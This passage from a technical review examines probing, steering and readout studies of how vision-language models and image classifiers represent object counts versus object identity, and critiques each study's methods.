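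Chandhok and colleagues reply that the encoder can't be the main problem for recognition or counting, since probes recover both from it with more than 90% accuracy. They blame the encoder only for errors on spatial relations. The disagreement comes partly from how each study tested the encoder. Tong and colleagues scored CLIP on matching images to captions, which also depends on its text encoder. In the PaintSkills scenes, a probe recovers the count from CLIP's image vectors 93.5% of the time, but CLIP picks the right caption, such as "There are three cats", only 49.0% of the time. Failing to match captions is therefore weak evidence that the image vectors lack the count.

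The reply also has a weakness, because PaintSkills scenes contain at most four objects, while Tong and colleagues deliberately chose images that CLIP distinguishes poorly. An encoder could pass the PaintSkills test and still fail to encode the count in a crowded photograph.

### Evidence from newer models

Chandhok and colleagues studied models from 2024 or earlier. Fu and colleagues, who also averaged the tokens, found much the same pattern for counting in newer models, including InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL, with counts up to 100. They did not train probes to identify the kind of object.

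PaliGemma 2 shows the opposite pattern. Alghisi and colleagues could read the count from its encoder with only 51% accuracy, but accuracy rose to as much as 99% inside the decoder. The decoder gets all its information about the image from the encoder, so it must have changed that information into a form that a linear probe can use.

With Qwen3.5-27B, the result depended heavily on the choice of probe. Probes on averaged features, trained on the 100 benchmark objects, recovered all the colour counts for at most 3.5% of objects across 14 encoders. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* then trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each patch, on 800 objects. It recovered the counts for 61.7% of objects from the encoder and 65.0% from the connector. The second probe had both a more flexible design and more data, so the improvement can't be attributed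 to avoiding the average alone. A more flexible probe can also do more of the counting itself, the concern Hewitt and Liang raised.

The gap between the probe's 65.0% and the model's 3.0% exaggerates the decoder's weakness, because the probe had 800 training examples of this exact task and the model had none. When given the same 800 examples, the model did about as well as the probe.

Chen and colleagues probed three models for the kind of object shown in greyscale pictures. In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, object identity was harder to read from the model's own encoder than from the original CLIP, but became readable again later in the model. In mPLUG-Owl, most of this recovery happened at the connector. Inside the decoder, these probes used the image tokens, whereas Chandhok and colleagues probed the output tokens. Information about an object can evidently remain in the image tokens, so the fall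 at LLaVA-1.5's output may occur because the model fails to move that information to the answer.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, found more direct evidence of this in LLaVA-NeXT, also called LLaVA-1.6. They asked about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. At each decoder layer, they applied the logit lens to the object's image tokens and measured whether the correct word, such as "red", ranked above the alternatives. They estimate that the image tokens contained the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-NeXT's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Allowing for mistakes by the probe, their lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. None of the questions involved counting, so this kind of failure is not limited to counting.

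Some newer models still struggle with fine-grained recognition, though not all to the same degree. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 68.4% for Molmo and 86.7% for its CLIP encoder, while Qwen2-VL was only 4.6 points behind its own encoder. A large loss is therefore not inevitable in this kind of architecture. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a mix of weak visual features, missing knowledge of categories, and poor links between vision and language. They also found that balancing general and fine-grained examples during instruction tuning improves fine-grained recognition, which supports the training-data explanation.

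None of these newer studies compares counting and recognition across the vision encoder, connector and language decoder of one model. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Geetha, Rakhmasari et al., 2026), a student project, did test both abilities in Qwen3-VL-4B, using images of two to five simple shapes. The model got 96.7% of the counting questions right and 80.6% of those about whether a given shape was present, so counting isn't always the harder task. But the probes used attention maps averaged over all the heads in a layer, which leave out the content of the vectors needed to compare the modules.

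## Probes for the correct count behind a wrong answer

LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, gave the wrong number for about a third of the images in Alghisi and colleagues' basic counting test. Yet a linear probe on the model's last layer recovered the right number for nearly every image. If the correct count is in the activations when the model answers wrongly, the error may occur in the last step, where the model turns a vector into a word.

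### Reading the count at every layer

The test had 729 arrangements of one to nine shapes, each drawn with 24 kinds of target, which makes 17,496 images. For five models with a language decoder, Alghisi and colleagues trained linear support vector machines, classifiers that separate groups with flat boundaries, to predict the count at each decoder layer. They tried four ways of reducing a layer's token vectors to a single one:

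- the last token of the whole sequence, which the model uses to produce its answer
- the last image token
- the average of the image tokens
- the average of all the tokens

They also probed the average output of the vision encoder. Finally, they applied the logit lens to the last token at each layer.

In every model except PaliGemma 2, a probe could already solve the task from the encoder's average output. In the decoder's lower layers, probes did better on the average of the image tokens than on the last image token, but the gap narrowed in higher layers. The last token of the sequence likewise caught up with the overall average. So the decoder gradually gathers information about number into single tokens. At LLaVA-OneVision's last layer, the probe on the last token was almost perfect, while the model's own output layer was about 30 points less accurate on the same vector. The other four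 models showed a similar drop, and Alghisi and colleagues conclude that the output layer is the main source of errors.

The output layer is also linear, but it has to work for every topic the model can discuss, whereas the researchers fitted the probe to these particular images. The drop shows that the count is present in a form the output layer doesn't use. It doesn't show whether the fault lies in the output layer or in earlier layers that failed to put the count into a form the output layer uses.

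Alghisi and colleagues then retrained only the output layer. For the synthetic test, they trained it on ten other kinds of object, such as white shapes and coloured plus signs, and tested it on the original 24. For photographs, they trained it on 3,000 images from PixMo-Count, with each count equally common.

| Model | Synthetic shapes, before → after | Photographs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
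| InternVL3 | 52.3% → 73.5% | 67.1% → 70.5% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7% → 66.6% | 46.3% → 51.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5% → 81.1% | 46.1% → 49.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9% → 89.3% | 66.7% → 74.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7% → 80.1% | 62.6% → 65.6% |

The average gain was 17.1 points on shapes but only 4.5 on photographs, and the largest gain was 21 points. A better readout therefore fixes many of the errors on simple images but few of those on photographs.

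Even on shapes, LLaVA-OneVision reached only 81%, while the probe had been almost perfect. Part of the difference is that the probe was trained on the same 24 kinds of object it was tested on. The test images also repeat each arrangement 24 times in different shapes and colours. If the cross-validation put versions of the same arrangement in both the training and test sets, the probe could have succeeded partly by memorising arrangements. Some errors seem to start before the output layer. When the question listed the possible answers, the models did better on nine objects than on seven or eight, and this pattern remained after the retraining.

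Weaker models may fail differently. Fu and colleagues found that the three weakest of their seven models tended to repeat a few numbers whatever the image showed, and that the readable count faded in the decoder's late layers. Retraining the output layer can't recover information lost in earlier layers.

They also tested how the language models represent numbers without an image. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n." for every n from 1 to 100, took the activations at layer 12, and projected them onto the direction in which they varied most. In the four stronger models, the positions closely followed the order of the numbers, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.64 in the weaker ones. Perhaps a decoder with poorly ordered numbers has more trouble turning a visual quantity into a word. But the comparison covers only seven models, and InternVL3-1B had the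 worst counting accuracy despite a fairly high correlation of 0.81.

### Probing for the truth, the answer and the error

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained probes on the same activations to predict the true count, the number the model goes on to give, and whether that number is wrong. They used two small InternVL2 models and two Qwen3-VL models, and probed the last text token at every decoder layer. Four synthetic datasets had 1,170 images each, and each image showed one to nine circles, squares or triangles, with colours and shapes either uniform or mixed. The fifth dataset was CountBench, a set of real images, limited to those with at most nine objects.

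They compared four kinds of probe. The simplest computes a single number, $w^\top x + b$, and rounds it. A logistic regression learns a separate direction for each count. A circular probe projects the activation onto a plane and reads the count from the angle. The most flexible, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has a hidden layer of 512 units.

The rounding probe did poorly, especially in later layers, so the models don't represent the count simply as a value that increases along one line. On the synthetic images, the other three probes had F1 scores above 80% and were almost perfect on Qwen3-VL-8B. F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its hits that are right. Probes for the true count levelled off in earlier layers, while those for the model's answer peaked near the end.

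With nine equally common counts, F1 is close to accuracy, so these scores can be used to estimate how often a probe is right when the model is wrong. InternVL2-1B was right on 26.5% of the images with mixed colours and shapes. If a probe is right on 80% of those images, then on at least 53.5% of them the probe is right and the model is wrong, which is 73% of the model's errors. This is good evidence that a probe can often recover the correct count when the model answers wrongly, but it doesn't show whether the model could have used that count.

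The error detectors are less convincing. They scored above 90% on InternVL2-1B, but that model is wrong on 70% to 76% of the synthetic images. If the F1 score is for finding errors, a detector that flags every image would score between 83% and 87%. A detector can also predict errors from the number of objects, because models make more mistakes on images with more objects. El-Shangiti and colleagues explain the high scores of detectors trained on the vision encoder this way, and call the correlation spurious. Detectors trained on the last text token could do the same, since the count is readable there too.

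### What "misaligned" means

A layer can contain both the true count and the model's eventual answer, so El-Shangiti and colleagues tested whether the two probes read them from the same directions, using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). Researchers normally apply SVCCA to activations, but both probes receive identical activations, so the team applied it to the probes' weights instead.

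1. Each probe has a weight matrix, $W_{\text{gt}}$ for the true count and $W_{\text{out}}$ for the model's answer. Each row is a direction in activation space that counts as evidence for one number.
2. A singular value decomposition of each matrix finds a few perpendicular directions that capture most of what its rows do. The top $k$ of these form the columns of $U_{\text{gt}}$ and $U_{\text{out}}$.
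3. The singular values $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_k$ of $U_{\text{gt}}^\top U_{\text{out}}$ measure the overlap. The first is the cosine of the smallest angle between any direction in one set and any direction in the other. Each later value does the same for the directions that remain.
4. The score is the average:

$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

Suppose one probe uses the east–west and north–south directions in a room, and the other uses east–west and up–down. They share one direction and the other two are perpendicular, so the values are 1 and 0 and the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means that both probes use the same subspace. "Misaligned" means that the score is low, so the directions that best sort images by true count mostly differ from those that best sort them by the model's answer.

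The circular and MLP probes scored close to zero, the rounding probe scored higher, and logistic regression fell in between. The two probes in a pair often came from different layers, because El-Shangiti and colleagues chose the best layer for each, but the scores stayed low even when the layers were close together.

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. A natural baseline is the score for two probes trained on the same labels from different random starts. An MLP can reach the same accuracy with very different weights, so two MLPs that both predict the true count might also score close to zero. El-Shangiti and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds but do not report this comparison, so the low scores may be due to the probes as much as to the model.

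### Steering and re-prompting

A steering test gives more direct evidence, because it changes the activations and checks whether the answer follows. El-Shangiti and colleagues ran it on InternVL2-1B only. If $y$ is the true count, $\hat{y}$ is the model's first answer, and $w_y$ and $w_{\hat{y}}$ are the logistic probe's directions for those numbers, they replaced the last prompt token's activation $x$ at one layer with

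$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{w_y - w_{\hat{y}}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}} \rVert}$$

where $n$ is the length of the vector and $\alpha$, which they varied from 5 to 65, sets the strength. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction.

Accuracy rose from about 27% to nearly 46% on images with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two of the other datasets. Random pushes left accuracy near its starting level or lowered it, so the probe's directions affect the answer.

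But the researchers had to supply the true count to choose the direction. The test shows that pushing the activation towards "three" makes the model more likely to answer "three", which might work just as well on an image of five objects. It doesn't show that the model already had the right count. The pushes are also large. For an activation of about 900 entries, an $\alpha$ of 30 adds a vector as long as the activation itself.

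The control also has a weakness. When the first answer is already right, $w_y$ and $w_{\hat{y}}$ are identical, so the formula gives no direction. El-Shangiti and colleagues don't explain how they handled those images. If random pushes alone disturbed correct answers, the comparison would be biased in the probe's favor.

Their practical method re-prompts the model without changing its activations. A detector estimates the probability that the first answer is wrong. If this is at least 0.5, the model gets the question again, along with its first answer and the statement "That's definitely wrong." They compared this method with re-prompting on every image and with re-prompting on the same number of randomly chosen images.

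| Model and images | First answer | Re-prompt all | Re-prompt at random | Re-prompt when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B, mixed shapes and colours | 26.5% | 23.5% | 24.0% | 31.8% |
| InternVL2-4B, mixed shapes and colours | 34.6% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mixed shapes and colours | 79.3% | 84.3% | 80.3% | 83.8% |
| InternVL2-1B, CountBench | 40.2% | 49.2% | 46.8% | 47.0% |
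| Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench | 79.9% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 88.6% |

The largest gain, 15.6 points for InternVL2-4B, comes mostly from the second attempt rather than the detector, since random re-prompting gained 11.1 points. The detector matters more for Qwen3-VL-8B, where re-prompting only the images it selects gains nearly as much as re-prompting every image, with far fewer images re-prompted.

A model can improve when re-prompted without having held the right count. Telling it that its answer is wrong rules out one of nine numbers, and a blind guess among the other eight would be right 12.5% of the time. On the synthetic images, InternVL2-1B corrected between 8% and 17% of the errors that the detectors caught, which is about what guessing would achieve. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected between 25% and 61%, so its second attempt seems to draw on better information about the image.

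### Are the images too simple?

Che and colleagues object that probing reveals little about counting when the images are this plain. They state that a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy "even before the LVLM processes the input", though they don't describe an experiment behind the figure. If the figure is right, a near-perfect score at a late layer can't show that the model did any counting in the layers before it.

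Their own dot images show how this could happen. Each image is a grid of 144 squares, with equal-sized dots centred in separate squares. A linear probe on the average vector could therefore get the count from covered area alone, without any part of the model distinguishing one dot from another. The shapes that Alghisi and colleagues used also sit in separate grid cells, so the average vectors for those images carry a similar cue.

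Che and colleagues largely removed this cue by training a count probe on the average of only the tokens that cover objects. The probe's accuracy started low and rose sharply between layers 15 and 23 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This curve is much more informative than one that stays near 100% throughout, but the probe was an MLP, which can compute part of the count itself.

The objection doesn't hold for PaliGemma 2, since a linear probe on its encoder got the count right only about half the time, even on these plain shapes. It also applies less to probes on the last text token than to probes on averaged image tokens. The last text token starts as fixed text with no information about the image, so any image information the probe finds in it must have come through attention heads. But that information could be only a rough measure of how much of the image the objects cover, which in these datasets is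 nearly as good as a count.

Neither Alghisi and colleagues nor El-Shangiti and colleagues ran a shuffled-label control. Chandhok and colleagues did, but their control doesn't address the objection from Che and colleagues, because such a control can't show whether a probe uses number or covered area.

Real images are a better test because their objects vary in size, so total object area is a poor guide to number. El-Shangiti and colleagues repeated their pipeline on CountBench and report that the findings hold. Alghisi and colleagues did not probe photographs, but retraining the output layer on photographs brought only small gains, which suggests that the count is harder to read in those cases.

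Steering avoids part of the objection, since steering along a direction that reflected only a useless by-product of simple images shouldn't change the answer. But it has been tried on only one small model and only with synthetic images. Che and colleagues also criticize *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2026), but that study combines probing with causal tests, so the objection applies to only part of it.

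### The missing probes for object naming

Neither of the two main studies probed for the kind of object, although both had the labels to do so. Alghisi and colleagues asked their models to name the shapes and colours before the counting tests. InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision named both perfectly, and all seven models scored at least 91%. Yet InternVL3 counted only 52.3% of the images correctly. This compares recognition and counting in the same model and on the same kinds of object, but only through the model's answers.

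El-Shangiti and colleagues found that when all the shapes in an image had the same colour, Qwen3-VL-8B's counting accuracy was 90.6% if they were also the same shape and 67.0% if the shapes were mixed. The model only had to give the total number of objects, so it didn't need to distinguish triangles from circles. Shape and number may share directions in the last token's activation, or mixed shapes may be harder to pick out. Probing the same activations for shape, with the same steering test, could help distinguish these explanations.

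The studies also leave open whether the faulty readout is specific to numbers. Retraining the output layer to count might improve or damage object naming, but Alghisi and colleagues tested the retrained models only on counting. Plain shapes are a poor test for correct recognition behind a wrong answer, because the models hardly ever misname them. Harder questions, like those Veikherman and colleagues asked about objects in photographs, would be a better test.

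## Probes that separate telling objects apart from knowing how many there are

A probe on one averaged vector may measure how much area the objects cover instead of how many there are. Two studies instead split counting into stages and probed each stage separately.

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) propose that visual counting has three stages. Individuation picks out the separate objects, magnitude awareness represents how many there are, and symbolic mapping turns that quantity into a number word. To find out which stage fails, they trained a tiny VLM from scratch so that they would know exactly which quantities its training covered. Its vision encoder and language decoder have two layers each, and its vectors have 32 entries.

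The images are 19-by-19 Go boards, and the task is to count the black stones. Each stone is as wide as a patch, so every image token corresponds to one position on the board. The boards also contain white stones as distractors. The number of white stones differs from the number of black stones by up to 30, so the total number of stones doesn't reveal the answer.

The model first learned to count letters in strings of 361 characters, with up to 99 copies of the target letter. While this text training continued, it learned to count stones on boards with at most 49 black ones. By the end, it could write any number from 50 to 99 but had never been trained to give one as an answer about a board.

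The model counted stones on boards perfectly up to 49 and scored 0% from 50 onwards. It counted letters perfectly up to 99, but its accuracy collapsed at 100, so it hadn't learned a general rule for counting text either.

### The hidden number

To check whether the encoder still picks out the stones on fuller boards, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe on its output, using only boards with up to 49 black stones. The probe takes one token's vector at a time and outputs 1 if that position holds a black stone and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of these labels is what they call the hidden number:

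$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{361} f_{\text{probe}}(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of token $i$. They compare the hidden number with the true count $N_G$ and with the model's answer $N_P$:

$$\text{vision gap} = |N_H - N_G| \qquad \text{language gap} = |N_H - N_P|$$

If the probe correctly labels every position on a board with 75 black stones and 60 white ones, 75 positions get a 1, the other 286 get a 0, and the hidden number is 75. If the model answers "49", one of its common mistakes, the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26, so the method attributes the whole error to the stages after the encoder.

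The vision gap stayed near zero on boards with up to 120 stones, while the language gap jumped once they had 50. Pang and colleagues conclude that the encoder tells the stones apart without trouble and that the failure occurs later in the model.

They also tested whether the model uses these tokens. On boards with up to 49 stones, they hid $k$ black-stone tokens from the attention calculation, which should lower the answer by exactly $k$. Their main text states that this happened for every $k$ from 1 to 5, but their detailed results show that it happened almost always for up to three stones, less often for four, and in only about three-quarters of cases for five (they give both 77.2% and 73.25%). This is still good evidence that the answer depends on the individual stone tokens, though only for boards that the model already counts correctly.

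### The experimenters do the adding

The hidden number is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because Pang and colleagues do the adding themselves. The probe shows only that each token's vector records whether its own position holds a black stone. On the 75-stone board, that information is spread across 75 separate vectors, and the probe would give the same result even if no part of the network combined them. Under Alghisi and colleagues' definition of counting, the probe tests the matching step but not the tally.

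This is also a weak test of individuation. No stone spans two tokens and no token contains parts of two stones, so the grid has already separated the objects. The probe only has to tell a black stone from a white one or an empty position, which is a very simple kind of recognition. It would probably do just as well on the raw pixels of each patch, with 120 stones or with 300, but Pang and colleagues don't report that control. Hewitt and Liang's random-label test wouldn't help much, because it tests whether the probe memorises, and the worry here is that the task is too easy.

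The errors in the masking test suggest how the model might combine information about the stones. Suppose an attention head spreads its weight evenly over the board. Its output then reflects the share of positions with black stones, and the decoder could learn to turn a share of 49/361 into "49". Hiding five of the stones also removes their positions from the average, so the share becomes 44/356. On a full board, that share corresponds to about 44.6 stones, which rounds to 45 instead of the expected 44.

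If all counts are equally common, this calculation predicts no errors for up to three hidden stones, errors on about 2% of boards with four, and errors on 20% of boards with five. Pang and colleagues found similar error rates. They attribute the errors at five to a shift in the distribution of attention, which fits this explanation, though other mechanisms might fit too. If this explanation is right, the model estimates a density and may never represent the stones as separate things.

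### Looking for a total inside the model

A comparison task gives better evidence that the model represents quantity. The model receives a board and a string of characters and answers whether there are as many black stones as target letters. Training again included only boards with up to 49 stones. Pang and colleagues report that accuracy stayed above 70% on boards with 50 to 99 stones. Guessing would get half right, and the model never named the number correctly on boards of this size. No single token contains the answer, so the network must combine information from different parts of the board.

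It may do so only roughly. Accuracy began to fall midway through that range and was at chance from 100 stones upward. This contradicts an example in the paper's introduction, where the model correctly matches 110 stones to 110 characters. The result also depends on how far apart the two counts were in the mismatched pairs, which Pang and colleagues don't specify. If a typical mismatch was 60 stones against 90 letters, a vague sense of quantity would be enough to detect it.

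They then probed both layers of the decoder, report 100% accuracy on boards with 50 to 99 stones, and conclude that the exact number survives up to the output. However, they describe these probes as an extension of the earlier method, using classifiers trained on boards with at most 49 stones. A classifier that chose among counts could never output "75", because 75 was not among its training labels. The probes are almost certainly labelling single positions again, so their accuracy would show only that the stones remain recognisable, and would give no evidence about a total.

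This kind of information can persist without being useful. Each layer only adds to a running total, so a record of the stone at one position can pass through unchanged. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) cites research in which probes learned to predict properties that made no difference to the model's original task.

It is better to look for a total in a single vector that the answer depends on, such as the last token of the prompt. El-Shangiti and colleagues could read the count there in other models, although covered area was nearly as good a cue in their images. Fu and colleagues also read the number from one vector, an average over patches, so their result doesn't depend on researchers adding up labels. But their images contained only 12 different quantities, and the larger ones were so far apart (29, 46, 74 and 100) that a probe could separate them without anything like an exact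 count.

### The same test on Qwen3-VL-32B

Pang and colleagues repeated the main tests on Qwen3-VL-32B because the other open models they tried did badly even with fewer than ten stones. They used six-by-six boards with 0 to 20 black stones and again sized each stone to fill one token. They prompted the model to write a short check, such as a count for each row, before answering.

The model's accuracy on letters stayed above 50%, but its accuracy on stones dropped sharply above five stones and approached zero by 15. The vision gap averaged less than 0.1 stones, while the language gap grew quickly above four stones. Probe accuracy was 99.4% at the encoder's output, stayed above 99% through the first 40 decoder layers, and declined mildly over roughly the last 20.

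So this model's errors on small boards don't come from the encoder losing stones, which agrees with what Chandhok and colleagues found for older models. The other objections still apply, because each stone still fills one token and the researchers still do the adding. With the written check, the language gap is also the same whether the model miscopies one row and adds the rows correctly or copies every row correctly and adds them up wrong.

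### The fractured magnitude hypothesis

Pang and colleagues explain their results with what they call the fractured magnitude hypothesis. They propose that VLMs learn separate representations of quantity for images and text, rather than a common number scale, and link the two only for quantities paired in training. Their small model would then represent 75 stones and 75 letters separately, with no link from its representation of the stones to the word "75". If so, more training data would extend the range of quantities the model can count without giving it a general ability to count. They argue for designs that force the two representations together.

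Their most direct evidence comes from the decoder's attention heads. They removed heads one at a time to find the smallest set that each task needs, and in 73.58% of cases the sets for counting stones and counting letters had no head in common. But this decoder has only four heads, two in each layer. If each task needed a single head, picked at random, the sets would not overlap 75% of the time. Without such a baseline, the figure is very weak evidence that the two tasks use different heads.

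The comparison task is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. If the two kinds of quantity shared nothing beyond the pairs seen in training, the model should match 75 stones to 75 letters no better than chance. The paper reports that it does better than chance, so at least a rough common scale seems to extend past 49.

The wrong answers are also ambiguous. Above 49 stones, the model mostly answered "49", "5" or "6", or gave no answer. Pang and colleagues treat these as defaults memorised from training, but the fives could also be correct first digits. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, and in its training on boards an answer that began with 5 was always just "5", so when shown 57 stones it might write the 5 and then stop. If the fives came mainly from boards with 50 to 59 stones, the model would still be partly able to turn visual quantity into number words.

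It is also unclear whether the hypothesis explains why Qwen3-VL-32B, a large commercial model, miscounts eight stones. Che and colleagues note that Qwen3-VL's training included extra counting data. Unlike a small model that has never had to answer "75" about a picture, it has surely been trained on pictures of eight things described as eight.

A more direct test would be to train a count probe on the decoder's activations for strings of letters and then apply it to boards. If the probe transferred, that would mean the decoder represents both kinds of count on the same scale. Pang and colleagues don't report such a test.

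### Separate probes for objects and for number

Che and colleagues probed two stages of counting in Qwen2.5-VL-7B without adding up any labels. Their first probe tests whether two image tokens belong to the same object. For tokens with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, it computes

$$\text{score}(x_i, x_j) = (W x_i)^\top (W x_j)$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix that reduces each vector to 64 numbers. The score is high when the two reduced vectors point in similar directions. It is called quadratic because it multiplies entries of one vector by entries of the other. A linear probe could only add up evidence from each token separately, such as "this patch is furry" and "that patch is furry", and couldn't check whether the two match.

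The second probe is the multilayer perceptron that reads the count from the average of the tokens covering objects. The averaging makes it a useful contrast to the hidden number. If every dot's token had the same vector $h$, the average would be $h$ for three dots and also for five:

$$\frac{h+h+h}{3} = \frac{h+h+h+h+h}{5} = h$$

The probe can do well on dots only if the tokens contain information about more than their own dot, which only the network can add.

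The same-object score rises gradually through the early and middle layers and falls in the late ones. The count probe's score rises sharply between layers 15 and 23, where the paper's patching experiments show number information moving from the image tokens to the end of the prompt. We would expect this order if the model first groups the tokens that belong to the same object and then counts the objects, but it doesn't show that the counting uses the grouping. Testing that would require disrupting the same-object information and checking whether the count disappears too.

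The heights of the two curves can't be compared because Che and colleagues score the probes differently. They score the same-object probe by AUC, the probability that a random pair from the same object gets a higher score than a random pair from different objects. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They score the count probe by accuracy, and guessing among ten equally common counts gives 10%. An AUC of 0.8 therefore isn't equivalent to an accuracy of 80%, and it means nothing if one curve lies above the other or if they cross. Readers can still compare where each curve rises and falls, although this depends partly on how flexible each probe is.

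Che and colleagues used both their dot pictures and real images from CountBenchQA. Each dot is about 8 pixels across and sits in the middle of a 28-pixel square, the area that one token covers in Qwen2.5-VL's decoder, so no two tokens ever belong to the same dot. The same-object probe's positive examples must therefore have come from the real images, and the dots can't show how the model binds the parts of an object together.

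### Individuation is different from classification

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi et al., 2025) introduced the same-object probe and applied it to vision encoders without a language decoder. The probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, an encoder trained without labels, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It reached 82.9% on CLIP. The quadratic probe also beat one that first assigned each patch to a class, such as "car", and then checked whether the classes matched. So the encoder has information about which object a patch belongs to, beyond what kind of object it is.

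One of their test images shows two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the encoder's early layers, the probe's scores follow surface features such as colour. In the middle layers they separate the individual cars, and in the later layers they group all the cars together. The later layers would therefore be useful for naming the cars but poor for counting them. A similar shift might explain why the same-object score falls in the late layers of Qwen2.5-VL's decoder, though one image is weak evidence for this.

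The probe does not fully separate telling objects apart from recognizing their class. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that it was 12 to 13 points worse at telling two objects apart when they belonged to the same class. The gap was about the same after matching for distance and size. Counting usually involves objects of the same class, so the probe can score well overall and still be weak on the pairs that matter for counting.

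The distance between patches also affects the score. On photographs from COCO, a standard image set, the probability that the probe linked two patches of one object fell from 0.69 for close neighbours to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. Singal found a similar decline in CLIP. Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, so a probe can score well partly by linking whatever is close together. Che and colleagues report no control for distance.

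Li and colleagues also changed the activations at one layer of DINOv2. They isolated the component that their probe uses, shuffled it among the patches, and retrained small networks for semantic segmentation, which labels each part of an image with a class, and instance segmentation, which also separates the objects.

| Same-object component | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation |
|---|---|---|
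| Unchanged | 44.1% | 35.1% |
| Shuffled among patches | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Half replaced by the true object's average | 44.9% | 36.4% |
| Fully replaced by the true object's average | 43.6% | 37.0% |

Shuffling hurts both classification and instance segmentation, but instance segmentation more. Mixing in some of the correct information helps both, while full replacement helps only instance segmentation and slightly lowers the classification score. This suggests that the two abilities are partly separate in a vision encoder. The evidence falls short of a double dissociation, because no change harmed instance segmentation while sparing classification, and Li and colleagues did not test counting.

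*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) reports something similar in complete VLMs. These models track which features belong together using indices that depend on an object's position, not its content. The paper traces errors such as mixing up the colours of two shapes to failures of this indexing. *The temporal window of individuation limits visual capacity* describes a comparable stage in human vision, where an individuated object can be little more than a placeholder in space and time, with its identity filled in later.

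Neither of the two main studies uses probes to compare counting with object naming. Pang and colleagues come closest by accident, since their stone probe measures a simple kind of recognition and the model's answer measures counting. But they never asked a model to name anything. Che and colleagues compare counting with recognising colours and shapes by checking which attention heads matter for each and by training a model on each. However, both of their probes concern steps within counting. Che and colleagues' real images come with the noun for the objects to be counted, so a third probe could be trained to read that noun from the same tokens at every layer. This would show whether the kind of object becomes readable before, alongside or after the number.

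## Whether vision networks use the number signals that can be read from them

Probes can show where in a network the number of objects becomes readable, but the network may never use that information. Image classifiers illustrate this well because they label the main object in a picture and cannot output a count.

### Number-tuned units in image classifiers

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network, which passes small filters over an image, to sort 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. It classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly. They then removed the part that chooses a category and gave the rest of the network 336 images, each containing 1 to 30 dots. One set of images had dots of similar size, another kept the dots' total area and density constant,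 and a third had varied shapes inside a constant outline.

Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) had a response that varied with the number of dots but not with the image set. Each of these units responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it, much like neurons recorded in monkeys. For more than half of them, that number was 1 or 2.

Nasr and colleagues then fed the responses of these units into a small second network and trained it to judge whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time on new pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The second network is a probe. It shows that the units contain information about number, but the classifier itself never makes this judgement. When the judgement was wrong, the units responded to their preferred numbers at 91% of the level on correct trials. But the second network received only these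 units' responses, so its errors would coincide with weaker responses whether or not the classifier used the units.

Kim, Jang and colleagues found similar units in untrained networks with random weights, according to *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), an article in their university's KAIST Breakthroughs. The units' responses were enough to compare two numbers of dots, even when total area or dot size was misleading. The team traced the tuning to earlier units whose responses rise or fall with number. A later unit that combines the two kinds can respond most to a number in between. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran the comparison on AlexNet, an early image classifier. A linear readout was right 84.5% of the time with random weights and 85.4% after training on ImageNet. High probe accuracy may therefore depend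 little on what the network has learned, so an untrained copy is a useful baseline.

### Problems with the test for tuning

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, also found that 12.8% of the units in an untrained network were tuned, but took this as a sign that the test was faulty. Nasr and colleagues had used seven images for each combination of number and image set. When Zhang and Wu used 20, the share of tuned units in the trained classifier fell from 9.6% to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. They concluded that the original result came from testing too many units on too few images.

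The most likely explanation for the fall to zero is that units responding to number also respond slightly to dot size or spacing. A tuned unit must show an effect of number but no detectable effect of the image set, and small effects are easier to detect with more images. Chance alone doesn't explain the fall, because about 1% of units with purely random responses would meet the p < 0.01 threshold for an effect of number however many images the researchers used. Units can still pass the test with 100 images per combination, as about 60% did in a network that Zhang and Wu trained to count these dots. But even that network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when object sizes varied 50% more than in training.

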